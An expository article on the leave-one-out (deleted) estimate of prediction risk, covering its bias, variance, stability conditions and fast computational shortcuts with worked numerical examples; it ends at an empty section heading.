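# The deleted (leave-one-out) estimate of risk: its bias, its variance and its irreducible sampling error

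## What the deleted estimate is and which risk it is meant to measure

The deleted estimate, better known as leave-one-out cross-validation, estimates how well a prediction rule will do on new cases, using only the cases that produced the rule. The statistician sets one case aside, builds the rule again from all the others, and checks its prediction for the missing case. The statistician repeats this for every case and takes the average loss as the estimate. The method needs no model of where the data came from, and it works with any procedure that turns data into predictions. The estimate is almost exactly right when averaged over many data sets, but it can be far off on a single one. Much of the theory since the 1970s concerns the size of that error.

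Efron (1983) gave a typical setting in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*. A doctor has measurements x for each past patient, such as age, weight and disease history, and an outcome y, whether the patient survived an operation. The pair z = (x, y) is a labelled example, and the sample S consists of n examples, z₁, …, zₙ. The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A learning algorithm A turns the sample into a prediction rule A(S), which gives a predicted y for any x. The algorithm is symmetric if the order of the examples does not affect the rule. A loss ℓ(A(S), z) scores the rule's prediction for one example against the true outcome. The 0-1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

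The true risk is the expected loss of the finished rule on a fresh example:

R(S) = E_z ℓ(A(S), z)

E_z is the average over all the values that the fresh example z might take, weighted by their probabilities, with S held fixed. With the 0-1 loss, R(S) is the probability that the rule errs on the next patient. R(S) depends on the sample, because a different sample would have given a different rule.

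### Three ways to estimate the true risk

Nobody can compute R(S) without knowing the distribution. The cheapest substitute is the resubstitution estimate, or training error, which is the average loss of the rule on its own examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)

*Stability Results in Learning Theory* (Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio, 2005) gives an example where the training error is 0 but the true risk is 1. Every label is 1, the inputs are drawn uniformly from an interval, and the algorithm memorises the sample, predicting 1 at the inputs in it and 0 everywhere else. The training error can be more reliable for histogram rules, which cut the input space into fixed cells and predict the majority label in each. *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) proves that it estimates the risk of these rules well when there are few cells compared with n. With twice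 as many cells as examples, however, it can miss the true risk by a half or more.

The holdout estimate avoids the problem by keeping a set T of m examples away from the algorithm and testing on those:

(1/m) Σ ℓ(A(S∖T), z), summed over the examples z in T

*Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) describes a cautious statistician who sets aside m of the n examples without looking at them and experiments freely with the rest. The resulting risk estimate is unbiased, but it applies to a rule built from only n − m examples and rests on only m tests. When n is small, the rule has too few examples to learn from and the estimate is imprecise.

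The deleted estimate takes m = 1 and repeats the exercise n times. Write S∖i for the sample without zᵢ. Then

D(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ)

Each example is used once to test a rule trained on the other n − 1 examples, which are nearly the full sample. For the memorising algorithm, D(S) is 1, equal to the true risk, because each removed input is new to the rule built without it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) presents the deleted estimate as the case K = n of K-fold cross-validation, which leaves out each of K blocks in turn. According to the same guide, the heavy computation does not produce a low variance. Any two of the n training sets share all but one of their examples, so the n losses averaged in D(S) are not independent.

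The formula needs an algorithm for samples of size n − 1, which the algorithm for size n does not always determine. For example, a k-nearest-neighbour rule predicts the most common label among the k sample points closest to x. After one example is removed, the rule could use either k neighbours or k − 1. Devroye and colleagues think the choice matters enough that one should speak of *a* deleted estimate, not *the* deleted estimate. Tuning raises a similar question. Kernel methods weight nearby examples by a smoothing parameter, and Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, points out that the calculation is easy if one keeps the same parameter for all n reduced samples and tedious if one has to find it again each time. But if the parameter came from the full sample, the "removed" example has already had some influence on the rule being tested on it, and the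 formula for D(S) no longer strictly applies.

### Five points on a line

In a small example, x is uniform between 0 and 10, and the label is 1 when x is above 5 and 0 otherwise. In practice nobody would know this distribution, but knowing it here lets us compute the true risk. The sample has three points with label 0, at x = 1, 2 and 4, and two with label 1, at x = 5.5 and 9. The algorithm is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives any x the label of the closest sample point.

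| Removed point | Its label | Closest remaining point | Deleted prediction | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the five predictions are wrong, so D(S) = 0.4. The training error is 0 because every sample point is its own nearest neighbour.

The rule trained on all five points switches from 0 to 1 at x = 4.75, halfway between 4 and 5.5. It errs only between 4.75 and 5, which is a fortieth of the line, so R(S) = 0.025. On this sample the training error of 0 is much closer to the true risk than the deleted estimate of 0.4 is. This is luck, because the rule's training error would also be 0 if the labels were coin flips and the true risk were 0.5. The deleted estimate is off partly because with five examples it can only be a multiple of 0.2, but the multiple nearest to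 R(S) is 0, which is still two steps from 0.4.

The holdout estimate is no better here. It is 0 if the points at 1 and 9 form the test set. If the test points are instead those at 5.5 and 9, only label 0 remains for training, and the estimate is 1.

### Which risk?

Discussions of cross-validation often call three different quantities "the error rate". The first is R(S), the true risk of the rule trained on this sample, S. The second is Rₙ, the mean of R(S) over all samples of size n, which is a property of the algorithm rather than of any one rule. The third is Rₙ₋₁, the same mean for samples with one example fewer. The three are quite different in the five-point case.

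| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| True risk R(S) of the rule trained on these five points | 0.025 |
| Average risk of size 5, R₅ | 19/192 ≈ 0.099 |
| Average risk of size 4, R₄ | 21/160 ≈ 0.131 |
| Deleted estimate D(S) | 0.4 |

Integrating over the positions of the sample points closest to 5 on each side gives the two averages. A good part of each comes from samples that fall entirely on one side of 5. These samples contain only one label, so the rule errs half the time. This happens in one in sixteen samples of size 5 and one in eight samples of size 4.

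For a symmetric algorithm, the mean of D(S) over all samples is exactly Rₙ₋₁, so Devroye and colleagues recommend viewing D(S) as an estimator of the risk at n − 1. Stone made the same point in 1974 and thought the added realism was worth the slight conservatism. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) states the identity for any architecture, loss and optimiser, and for any number of examples left out at a time.

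The deleted estimate could also be taken to measure the average true risk of the n deleted rules. In the five-point case, removing 1, 2 or 9 leaves the switching point at 4.75 and the risk at 0.025. Removing 4 gives a risk of 0.125, and removing 5.5 gives 0.15, so the average of the five is 0.07. *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction* (2026) treats the corresponding average over the K rules of K-fold cross-validation as what the procedure directly estimates. Like R(S), this kind of average depends on the sample, but it measures the risk of rules that nobody intends to use.

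Someone about to use a rule wants to know R(S). Efron measured every estimate against the true error rate for the given training set and thought distance from the average rate a less appropriate measure. Hjort likewise defines the error rate conditionally on the observed training set. The averages Rₙ and Rₙ₋₁ matter more to someone choosing an algorithm for future data sets. When statisticians call the deleted estimate noisy, they may be comparing it with either R(S) or an average. Here "noisy" always refers to the gap between D(S) and R(S), which is 0.375 in the example. How closely D(S) follows R(S) from one sample to the next, rather than scattering around the average, is partly an empirical question.

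### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Write G = D(S) − R(S) for the gap. It changes from sample to sample, and three numbers describe it:

- The bias is its mean, E G, which equals Rₙ₋₁ − Rₙ.
- The variance is the mean squared distance of G from its own mean, E (G − E G)².
- The mean squared error, or MSE, is E G², which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

The square root of the MSE is on the same scale as the risk, so it can be read as the size of a typical error. In the five-point setting the bias is 0.131 − 0.099, or about 0.032, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic on average. This bias is much smaller than the estimate's error of 0.375 on the one sample above.

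Rakhlin and colleagues use the same definitions with the sign of the gap reversed. The variance in question is that of the gap, which is not the variance of the estimate:

Var(G) = Var(D) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(D, R)

Suppose someone ignored the data and always reported 0.099 for the nearest-neighbour rule at n = 5. This estimate has no bias and no variance, but its MSE is not zero because R(S) varies. The covariance term lowers the MSE of an estimate that tends to rise and fall with R(S), and raises it for one that tends to move the opposite way.

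In an early simulation by Efron, cross-validation removed nearly all the bias of the training error but barely reduced its MSE. Each of 100 trials drew 14 cases from two overlapping groups and fitted a linear discriminant, a rule that separates the groups by a straight line. The training error was below the true error rate by 0.096 on average. Cross-validation raised it by 0.091 on average, leaving a bias of about −0.005. The MSE was 0.0206 with cross-validation and 0.0221 without it, so the estimates were typically off by 0.14 and 0.15. Fourteen cases is very few, and Efron reported that every method did much better with 100, though cross-validation and the ordinary bootstrap (which draws artificial samples from the data) still did worse than the other methods compared.

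### Stability

D(S) is computed from the losses of n rules, none of which is A(S). Whether those losses are informative about A(S) depends on how much a rule changes when one example is removed from the sample. Stability refers to how small that change is, and it can be measured in several ways. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) gives the definitions that most later work uses. In each definition, β is a bound on the change, so a smaller β means greater stability.

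Hypothesis stability bounds the expected change in loss on a fresh example:

E |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β, averaging over both S and z

In the five-point sample, removing the point at 5.5 moves the switch from 4.75 to 6.5. This changes the loss for every x between those values, which covers 17.5% of fresh examples. Hypothesis stability is the average of such percentages over all samples.

Error stability looks only at the change in true risk:

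|R(S) − R(S∖i)| ≤ β

The same removal raises the true risk by 0.125, not 0.175, because the two changes partly cancel: the new rule errs between 5 and 6.5 but no longer errs between 4.75 and 5. The changes cancel completely if the labels are fair coin flips. Every rule then has a true risk of one half, so β is 0 here even for an algorithm whose predictions all flip when one example is removed.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) require the error-stability bound to hold for every sample S, then mistakenly remark that hypothesis stability implies it. Hypothesis stability only bounds an average over samples, so an algorithm can satisfy it even if removing a point changes the risk by more than β on a few rare samples. It does imply the averaged version, E |R(S) − R(S∖i)| ≤ β.

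Uniform stability bounds the largest possible change in loss:

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β for every S, every i and every z

Removing 5.5 turns the correct prediction at x = 6 into an error, so the nearest-neighbour rule has β = 1, the worst possible value. With the 0-1 loss, β can only be 0 or 1, and a single prediction that can go from right to wrong makes it 1. An algorithm that returns the same rule whatever the sample has β = 0, and Rakhlin and colleagues treat it as the extreme stable case. Uniform stability is more useful for losses that vary smoothly. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that ridge regression and support vector machines, which both penalise complicated rules, are uniformly stable, with β shrinking in proportion to 1/n.

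The memorising algorithm shows why the choice of definition matters. Removing an example changes its rule at only one input, and a fresh example has probability zero of landing there. Its hypothesis stability is therefore perfect (β = 0), and its deleted estimate is exactly right, but its uniform stability is the worst possible. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define pointwise hypothesis stability, which measures the expected change in loss at the removed example. For the memorising algorithm that change is always 1, the difference between its training error and its true risk.

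### Early history

Testing a rule on held-out data is older than leaving out single examples. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the practice to Larson, who in 1931 randomly split a sample in an educational study to see how much worse a regression fit the part held out. The leave-one-out version grew out of discriminant analysis, the assignment of cases to known groups. According to Stone, Lachenbruch developed it after a suggestion in a 1963 paper by Mosteller and Wallace on disputed authorship.

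The usual citation is Lachenbruch and Mickey's 1968 article on error rates in discriminant analysis, which Efron recommends and Hjort credits with introducing the method. But Lachenbruch had already published an "almost unbiased" method alone in 1967, and Stone counts a 1966 paper by Hills among the key references. Bibliographies date the parallel Russian work by Luntz and Brailovsky, *On estimation of characters obtained in statistical procedure of recognition*, to 1969, but Devroye and colleagues date the pair's contribution to 1967, the same year as Lachenbruch's solo paper.

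The name comes from *Deleted Estimates of the Bayes Risk* (1973), in which Wagner used it for an estimate of a different risk. The Bayes risk is the smallest error probability that any rule could reach with full knowledge of the distribution, and it is 0 in the five-point setting. In 1978, Rogers and Wagner bounded the gap between the deleted estimate and the true risk of the trained rule, using the quantity that Kearns and Ron named hypothesis stability in 1999.

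Stone read his paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973 and published it in 1974. He used the leave-one-out criterion to choose a predictor as well as to assess one, which was new. He preferred "assessment" to "validation", which he said had "a ring of excessive confidence". He credited the first clear general statement of leave-one-out to a 1968 handbook chapter by Mosteller and Tukey, who wrote that repeating the test for every case "squeezes the data almost dry". They also recognised the practical difficulty of doing n full optimisations instead of one. To avoid this, they suggested fitting the rule once to all the data and then calculating, exactly or approximately, the effect of dropping each case.

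## Computing the estimate without n full refits

Mosteller and Tukey worried about having to run n full optimisations. With 10,000 examples and one minute of training per model, retraining for every deletion takes almost seven days.

"Training" has to include everything the algorithm does with the sample. If an analyst scales the variables, picks features or tunes a parameter, each of those steps must be repeated without zᵢ. Failing to repeat a step does the most harm when the step uses the labels. Suppose ten labels and 1,000 features are all coin flips, and the algorithm predicts with the one feature that best matches the labels. With probability 0.62, at least one feature matches all ten. In that case, picking the feature once, before deleting any examples, gives D(S) = 0, although the true risk is 0.5. If the algorithm picks the feature again after each deletion, the expected loss is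 exactly 0.5, because the removed label did not affect the choice.

### Least squares and ridge regression

For some algorithms a single fit gives all n deleted predictions exactly. Take a linear rule xᵀβ, with β chosen to minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼᵀβ)² + λ‖β‖²

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, and a positive λ gives ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, the fitted values are ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. The diagonal entry hᵢ = Hᵢᵢ is the leverage of example i, the amount by which the fitted value at xᵢ changes when yᵢ increases by one unit.

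Write ŷ₋ᵢ for the prediction at xᵢ from the rule trained on S∖i. Now put example i back, but with ŷ₋ᵢ as its label instead of yᵢ. The deleted rule already minimises the criterion over the other examples, and it fits the new one perfectly, so it is also the best rule for this altered sample. Only the ith label differs from the original sample, so the fitted value at xᵢ must have moved by hᵢ times the change in that label:

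ŷ₋ᵢ = ŷᵢ + hᵢ(ŷ₋ᵢ − yᵢ)

Rearranging gives the shortcut:

yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

The deleted residual is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, and D(S) is the average of the squared deleted residuals. The formula is exact provided that λ is the same in every deleted fit. The same argument holds when the model includes an unpenalized intercept.

Here is a straight line with an intercept, fitted by least squares to five points:

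| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Deleted residual | Its square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | −0.58 | 0.38 | −0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.32 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.06 | −1.06 | 0.22 | −1.36 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.80 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 8 | 8.24 | −0.24 | 0.92 | −3.00 | 9.00 |

The training error is 0.68 and the deleted estimate is 2.97. The point at x = 10 has the smallest residual of the five and the largest deleted residual, because it pulls the fitted line very close to itself. It accounts for under 2% of the training error but 61% of the deleted estimate. A direct refit confirms its deleted residual, since the line fitted to the other four points predicts 11 at x = 10, where the label is 8. A ridge penalty of λ = 10 on the slope lowers that point's leverage to 0.80, raises the training error to 0.84 and lowers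 the deleted estimate to 2.65.

A common variant, generalised cross-validation, replaces every hᵢ with the average leverage. In the example, the average is 0.4 and the result is 1.90, far below 2.97, because the average understates the leverage of the one extreme point. Such points are rare when the inputs are Gaussian and there are many examples. Under these conditions, Bellec (2025) proves in *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference I* that, for squared loss, Gaussian noise and any convex penalty, all n leverages lie within a constant times √(log n / n) of their average with high probability.

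Kernel ridge regression, which replaces the inputs with a matrix Q of similarities between examples, has the same shortcut with H = Q(Q + λI)⁻¹. *Fast Robust Kernel Regression*, a 2023 paper on sign gradient descent with early stopping, tested both formulas for tuning and found them faster than 10-fold cross-validation. Leave-one-out led to good predictions for kernel ridge regression, but to much worse predictions than 10-fold for a method with a different penalty, where H is hard to obtain.

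Dividing by 1 − hᵢ can be inexact even when the fitted values have the form Hy. Gradient descent stopped after a fixed number of steps gives such values without minimising the criterion, so the altered-label argument fails. Lu, Goodhill and Hu (2026), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*, compute the exact estimate for rules that apply a polynomial to the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, which include gradient descent of this kind. One eigendecomposition of an n × n matrix replaces the n refits. They point out that the estimate is unbiased for the risk at n − 1 examples only if the polynomial does not depend on the data; choosing it by minimising the estimate introduces bias.

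### Nearest neighbours and support vector machines

In k-nearest-neighbour regression the prediction is the average label of the k closest sample points. Kanagawa (2024), in *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression*, starts from a simple fact: the k nearest neighbours of xᵢ among the other points, together with xᵢ itself, are its k + 1 nearest neighbours in the full sample. Removing yᵢ from the average over those k + 1 points gives the deleted prediction, and so, for squared loss,

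D(S) for k neighbours = ((k + 1)/k)² × training error for k + 1 neighbours

This is the leverage formula again, since each label has weight 1/(k + 1) in its own fitted value. For these rules, the deleted estimate leaves open whether the deleted rule uses k or k − 1 neighbours, and here it uses k.

The earlier five-point sample, with labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 5.5 and 9, provides a check. The two-neighbour averages are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the training error is 0.1. Multiplying by 2² gives 0.4, the same value as deleting the points one at a time.

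On two real data sets, Kanagawa found that the shortcut agreed exactly with brute force. The brute-force time grew in proportion to n, while the shortcut's time hardly changed. Tied inputs break the formula, because xᵢ may then not be among its own nearest neighbours. With a single feature with many duplicate values, the shortcut overestimated the error at small k. It still gave the same k = 17 as brute force on one data set, but gave 17 instead of 21 on the other.

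Support vector machines allow a bound instead of an exact value. With labels −1 and 1, the machine predicts the sign of

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ κ(xⱼ, x)

where κ measures similarity and each weight αⱼ lies between 0 and a fixed ceiling. Examples with positive weight are the support vectors. Evgeniou, Pontil and Elisseeff (2004), in *Leave One Out Error, Stability, and Generalization of Voting Combinations of Classifiers*, state a result of Jaakkola and Haussler from 1998. If f₋ᵢ is the machine trained without example i, then

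yᵢ f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ yᵢ f(xᵢ) − αᵢ κ(xᵢ, xᵢ)

The right-hand side is the prediction with example i's own term removed and the other weights unchanged. Refitting those weights never makes the prediction for xᵢ worse. Deleting example i can therefore produce an error on it only if αᵢ κ(xᵢ, xᵢ) is at least yᵢ f(xᵢ). The fraction of examples that meet this condition is an upper bound on D(S), and computing it requires only the full fit.

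Examples with zero weight never count as errors, so the bound is at most the fraction of examples that are support vectors. Suppose a support vector has yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1 and κ(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1. With a weight of 0.3 it does not count as an error, but with a weight of 1.2 it does, even if the refitted machine would classify it correctly. When the machine separates the two classes perfectly, a cruder bound is d²/(nρ²), where ρ is the margin and d is the radius of the smallest sphere around the origin that contains the support vectors. The proofs assume that there is no separate bias term or that the penalty also covers it. Software commonly leaves the bias unpenalised, and Evgeniou and colleagues used the bound in that case too, without a proof.

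### One Newton step for other penalised models

Logistic regression and most other penalised models have no exact shortcut. Approximate leave-one-out replaces each refit with one step of Newton's method, starting from the full fit β̂, which minimises Σⱼ ℓ(yⱼ, xⱼᵀβ) + P(β), where P is the penalty. The step approximates the criterion without the deleted observation by a quadratic at β̂ and moves to the minimum of that quadratic.

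Let tᵢ = xᵢᵀβ̂ be the fitted value, and let sᵢ and cᵢ be the first and second derivatives of the loss at tᵢ. The full criterion has zero gradient at β̂. Without example i, the gradient there is −sᵢxᵢ, and the matrix of second derivatives loses the term cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. A Newton step seems to need a new matrix inverse for each i, but the Sherman–Morrison identity gives every one of them from the inverse M for the full criterion. With aᵢ = xᵢᵀMxᵢ, the approximate deleted prediction is

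tᵢ + sᵢ aᵢ / (1 − cᵢaᵢ)

For half the squared error, sᵢ = tᵢ − yᵢ, cᵢ = 1 and aᵢ is the leverage, so this reduces to the exact least-squares formula. For other losses, the approximation error comes from the change in curvature between the full fit and the deleted one. Pregibon noticed in 1981 that the step is very accurate for logistic regression, as *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) recounts.

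The influence function is an approximation that takes less computation. It keeps the full matrix and ignores the curvature lost when example i is deleted, so the correction is sᵢaᵢ, with no denominator. For the point at x = 10 in the regression example, this gives a deleted residual of −0.46 instead of the true value of −3. Omitting the denominator matters most for the points that dominate D(S).

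Computing even a single inverse is slow when there are many features. *RandALO* (Nobel, LeJeune and Candès, 2024) describes a randomised version that takes less computation than K-fold cross-validation and still converges to the true risk in high dimensions.

### How accurate the step is

The accuracy of the Newton-step and influence-function approximations depends on how the number of features p compares with the sample size n. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) studies logistic regression with Gaussian features and p far below √n. After one deletion, the Newton coefficients differ from the exact ones by about p/n², and the influence-function coefficients by about p^1.5/n², up to logarithmic factors. At n = 10,000 and p = 50, the Newton error is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The resulting error in a prediction is about √50 times larger,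 which is still thousands of times smaller than 1/√n = 0.01, ignoring constants.

Many modern problems have p comparable to n. Average leverage in least squares is p/n, so in these problems a single example's influence on its own fitted value does not vanish as the sample grows. Cong and Liu (2026), in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, restate a 2020 theorem of Rad and Maleki for smooth losses and penalties. Under this theorem, with Gaussian features and n/p fixed, the largest difference between the n approximate predictions and the exact ones is at most of order 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors. Cong and Liu extend the bound to predictions at new points, which prediction intervals require.

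The lasso is harder because its penalty, the sum of the absolute coefficients, has a kink at zero and sets many coefficients exactly to zero. The usual fix is to assume that those coefficients stay at zero after a deletion and to take the Newton step only in the others. This assumption is generally false, but *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it does little harm because only about √n coefficients, up to logarithmic factors, switch between zero and nonzero. For squared loss and the elastic net, which is the lasso plus a ridge term, Auddy and colleagues (2024) had bounded the gap between the approximate and exact estimates at order n^(−1/24), which is 0.68 at n = 10,000. Lin and colleagues reduce the bound to order (log n)^1.5/√n. An automated system built on the model Gemini 4 found the original proof. Bellec had already reached order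 1/√n for the elastic net, but only for losses with a bounded slope.

In November 2026, Bellec (2026) removed most of the remaining conditions on the penalty in a sequel, *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II*. Bellec constructs a suitable matrix M for any finite, strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The results for p comparable to n all assume Gaussian features and a penalty fixed in advance.

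| Work | Losses | Penalties | Expected gap in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bellec, part I | Smooth, with bounded slope | Smooth, elastic net or group lasso, with a ridge term | Order 1/√n |
| Lin and colleagues | Smooth, including squared loss | Lasso, group lasso and similar, with a ridge term | Order (log n)^1.5/√n |
| Bellec, part II | Bounded slope that changes gradually | Any finite, strongly convex penalty | Order 1/√n |

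The theorem that covers the widest range of penalties requires a loss with bounded slope. That admits logistic loss but rules out squared loss, so the theorem does not replace the one by Lin and colleagues. Their bound covers only the error from holding coefficients at zero. For a loss that is not quadratic, or a penalty that curves away from zero, the Newton step adds an error that they do not bound. The plain lasso, with no ridge term, falls outside all three rows. But when it is fitted with squared loss and the true model is sparse enough, Bellec proves in part I that approximate leave-one-out converges to the true risk for losses such as absolute error. Rubinstein and Hopkins say the accuracy of these approximations is still in serious question for neural networks, whose criterion is not convex.

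### When an approximation is good enough

An approximation is good enough when its error is small compared with the sampling error of the estimate, which is of order 1/√n even for a perfectly stable algorithm. Lin and colleagues make this comparison and conclude that the approximation is nearly as accurate as exact leave-one-out. But errors of the same order can differ greatly in size, and at n = 10,000 the factor (log n)^1.5 is about 28, before any constant. The theorems are a reason to expect a small approximation error, but they don't give its size on a particular data set.

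One can check the approximation by refitting the model exactly for perhaps 50 randomly chosen deletions and comparing the exact losses with the approximate ones. If n = 400 and the deleted losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sampling error is roughly 0.5/√400 = 0.025. An approximation that shifts the average loss by 0.002 then raises the typical error to at most 0.027, which is too small an increase to justify the other 350 refits. A shift of 0.02 would justify more exact refits, starting with the examples whose cᵢaᵢ is close to 1, where the small denominator magnifies any error in the curvature.

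## Checking the bias: an estimate for n − 1 examples

Over all samples of size n, the deleted estimate averages Rₙ₋₁, the average risk at size n − 1. The proof takes three lines:

1. E D(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ E ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ), because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.
2. E ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ) = E R(S∖i), because zᵢ is independent of S∖i and so acts as a fresh example for the rule trained on S∖i.
3. E R(S∖i) = Rₙ₋₁ for every i, because S∖i consists of n − 1 independent draws from the same distribution.

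Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, use the symmetry of the algorithm at line 3 to argue that all n terms have the same mean. Lemma 7 of Bousquet and Elisseeff also assumes symmetry. The assumption is convenient but not necessary, because if the remaining examples keep their order, S∖i has the same distribution whichever example is missing. *Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* (2018) credits the result to Luntz and Brailovsky and attributes the "almost" in "almost unbiased" to the missing example.

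The n deleted losses depend on one another, but line 1 holds anyway. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) makes this point for random splits that overlap, restating a 2010 result of Arlot and Celisse. Line 1 relies instead on zᵢ being independent of S∖i. If a hospital's file lists every patient twice, for example, a nearest-neighbour rule finds the duplicate of each removed record, and D(S) is 0 whatever the true risk. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) derives the bias that correlation causes under squared loss and many other losses, and adjusts the estimate for it. For complex models such as neural networks, the paper estimates this bias with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model.

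The proof doesn't depend on the form of A, so *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* can state the identity for any network architecture. But each retraining has to start from scratch. If it starts from the weights of the full fit, those weights already depend on zᵢ, and line 2 fails.

The identity can also bound the risk. *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information* (2022) leaves one example out of n + 1, which gives an unbiased estimate of the risk at size n. If a support vector machine can always separate the classes, it can misclassify a left-out example only if that example is a support vector. Rₙ is therefore at most the average number of support vectors among n + 1 examples, divided by n + 1. For example, if samples of 1,001 examples have 20 support vectors on average, the average risk at size 1,000 is at most 0.02.

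### One step of the learning curve

The learning curve plots Rₙ against n. The bias, Rₙ₋₁ − Rₙ, is the drop in the curve when the sample grows by one example. It is positive, and the estimate pessimistic, wherever the curve falls. Writing both risks as averages over the same S and the same fresh example z gives

Rₙ₋₁ − Rₙ = E [ℓ(A(S∖i), z) − ℓ(A(S), z)]

With uniform stability β, the difference in brackets is at most β in absolute value, so the bias is too. Hypothesis stability is enough for the same bound, because it limits the average absolute value of that difference.

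For ridge regression and support vector machines, β is of order 1/n. The actual bias is often much smaller. Burn (2025), in *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso*, reports a theorem of Burman that the bias is of order 1/n² when the number of features is fixed and suitable conditions hold. For example, if the expected risk with n examples is a + c/n, the bias is c/(n − 1) − c/n = c/(n(n − 1)).

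### Least squares with Gaussian inputs

In least squares, the whole learning curve has a formula. Let the inputs be d Gaussian features with covariance matrix Σ, and let the label be a linear function of them plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof of the average risk. For given inputs X, the error in the fitted coefficients has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, which adds σ² tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹) to the expected squared error on a fresh example. The mean of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), so for n > d + 1

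Rₙ = σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1))

and, for n > d + 2, the bias is

Rₙ₋₁ − Rₙ = σ²d / ((n − d − 1)(n − d − 2))

With n = 50 and d = 10, the true risk averages 1.256σ² and the deleted estimate averages 1.263σ², a bias of about 0.007σ². The sampling error is far larger. A squared Gaussian error with mean 1.26σ² has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.26σ², so the average of 50 of them, treated as independent, has a standard deviation of 0.25σ². The training error averages 0.8σ², which is 0.46σ² below the average true risk.

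With d = 45, the average risk is 12.25σ² and the expectation of the deleted estimate is 16σ². The leverage formula for deleted residuals gives the same expectation. Given the inputs, the ordinary residual has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), so the deleted residual has variance σ²/(1 − hᵢ). Under Gaussian inputs, the mean of 1/(1 − hᵢ) is (n − 2)/(n − d − 2), which is 48/3 = 16. The average leverage is 0.9, and n exceeds d by only 5, so deleting one example removes a large part of that surplus. At d = 48, the average risk is 49σ² and the deleted estimate has an infinite expectation, although it is finite on every sample.

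To verify the 0.007σ² bias by simulation, it is better to average R(S∖1) − R(S) than D(S) − R(S). Both averages estimate the bias, but the first is far less noisy because the two rules share 49 examples and the calculation uses no test labels. D(S) − R(S) has a standard deviation of 0.25σ², so it would take over 12,000 samples to bring the standard error of its average down to a third of the bias.

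### A bias that jumps

A learning curve can also drop almost all the way when a single example is added. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, study an algorithm that learns linear functions over a finite field, here the integers modulo a prime q. Each input is a vector of d whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, all equally likely. The label is a fixed weighted sum of the d numbers, modulo q. The algorithm picks at random one of the linear functions that fit every example in the sample.

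Two different linear functions agree on exactly a fraction 1/q of the inputs. The trained rule is therefore either perfect or wrong with probability 1 − 1/q. It is certain to be perfect only once the sample contains d linearly independent inputs. With fewer, at least q functions fit the sample equally well. For q = 101 and d = 10, the formulas of Nachum and colleagues give these values:

| n | Average risk Rₙ | Expected deleted estimate Rₙ₋₁ | Bias |
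| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 11 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

At n = 10, about 99% of samples contain ten independent inputs, and the rule trained on them has a true risk of 0. Each deleted rule is trained on only nine, so its prediction for the missing example is no better than a random guess among 101 values. At n = 11, each deleted rule is trained on ten examples, which removes nearly all of the bias.

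The jump is just as high in larger problems, and with d = 10,000 it occurs at n = 10,000. So no bound that shrinks with n can cover every algorithm. Large jumps are rare along any one curve, though. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the learning curve never rises, its steps add up to at most 1, so the bias can exceed 0.01 at fewer than 100 values of n. An analyst usually cannot tell whether their sample size is one of them.

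### Nearest neighbours, ridge regression and interpolation

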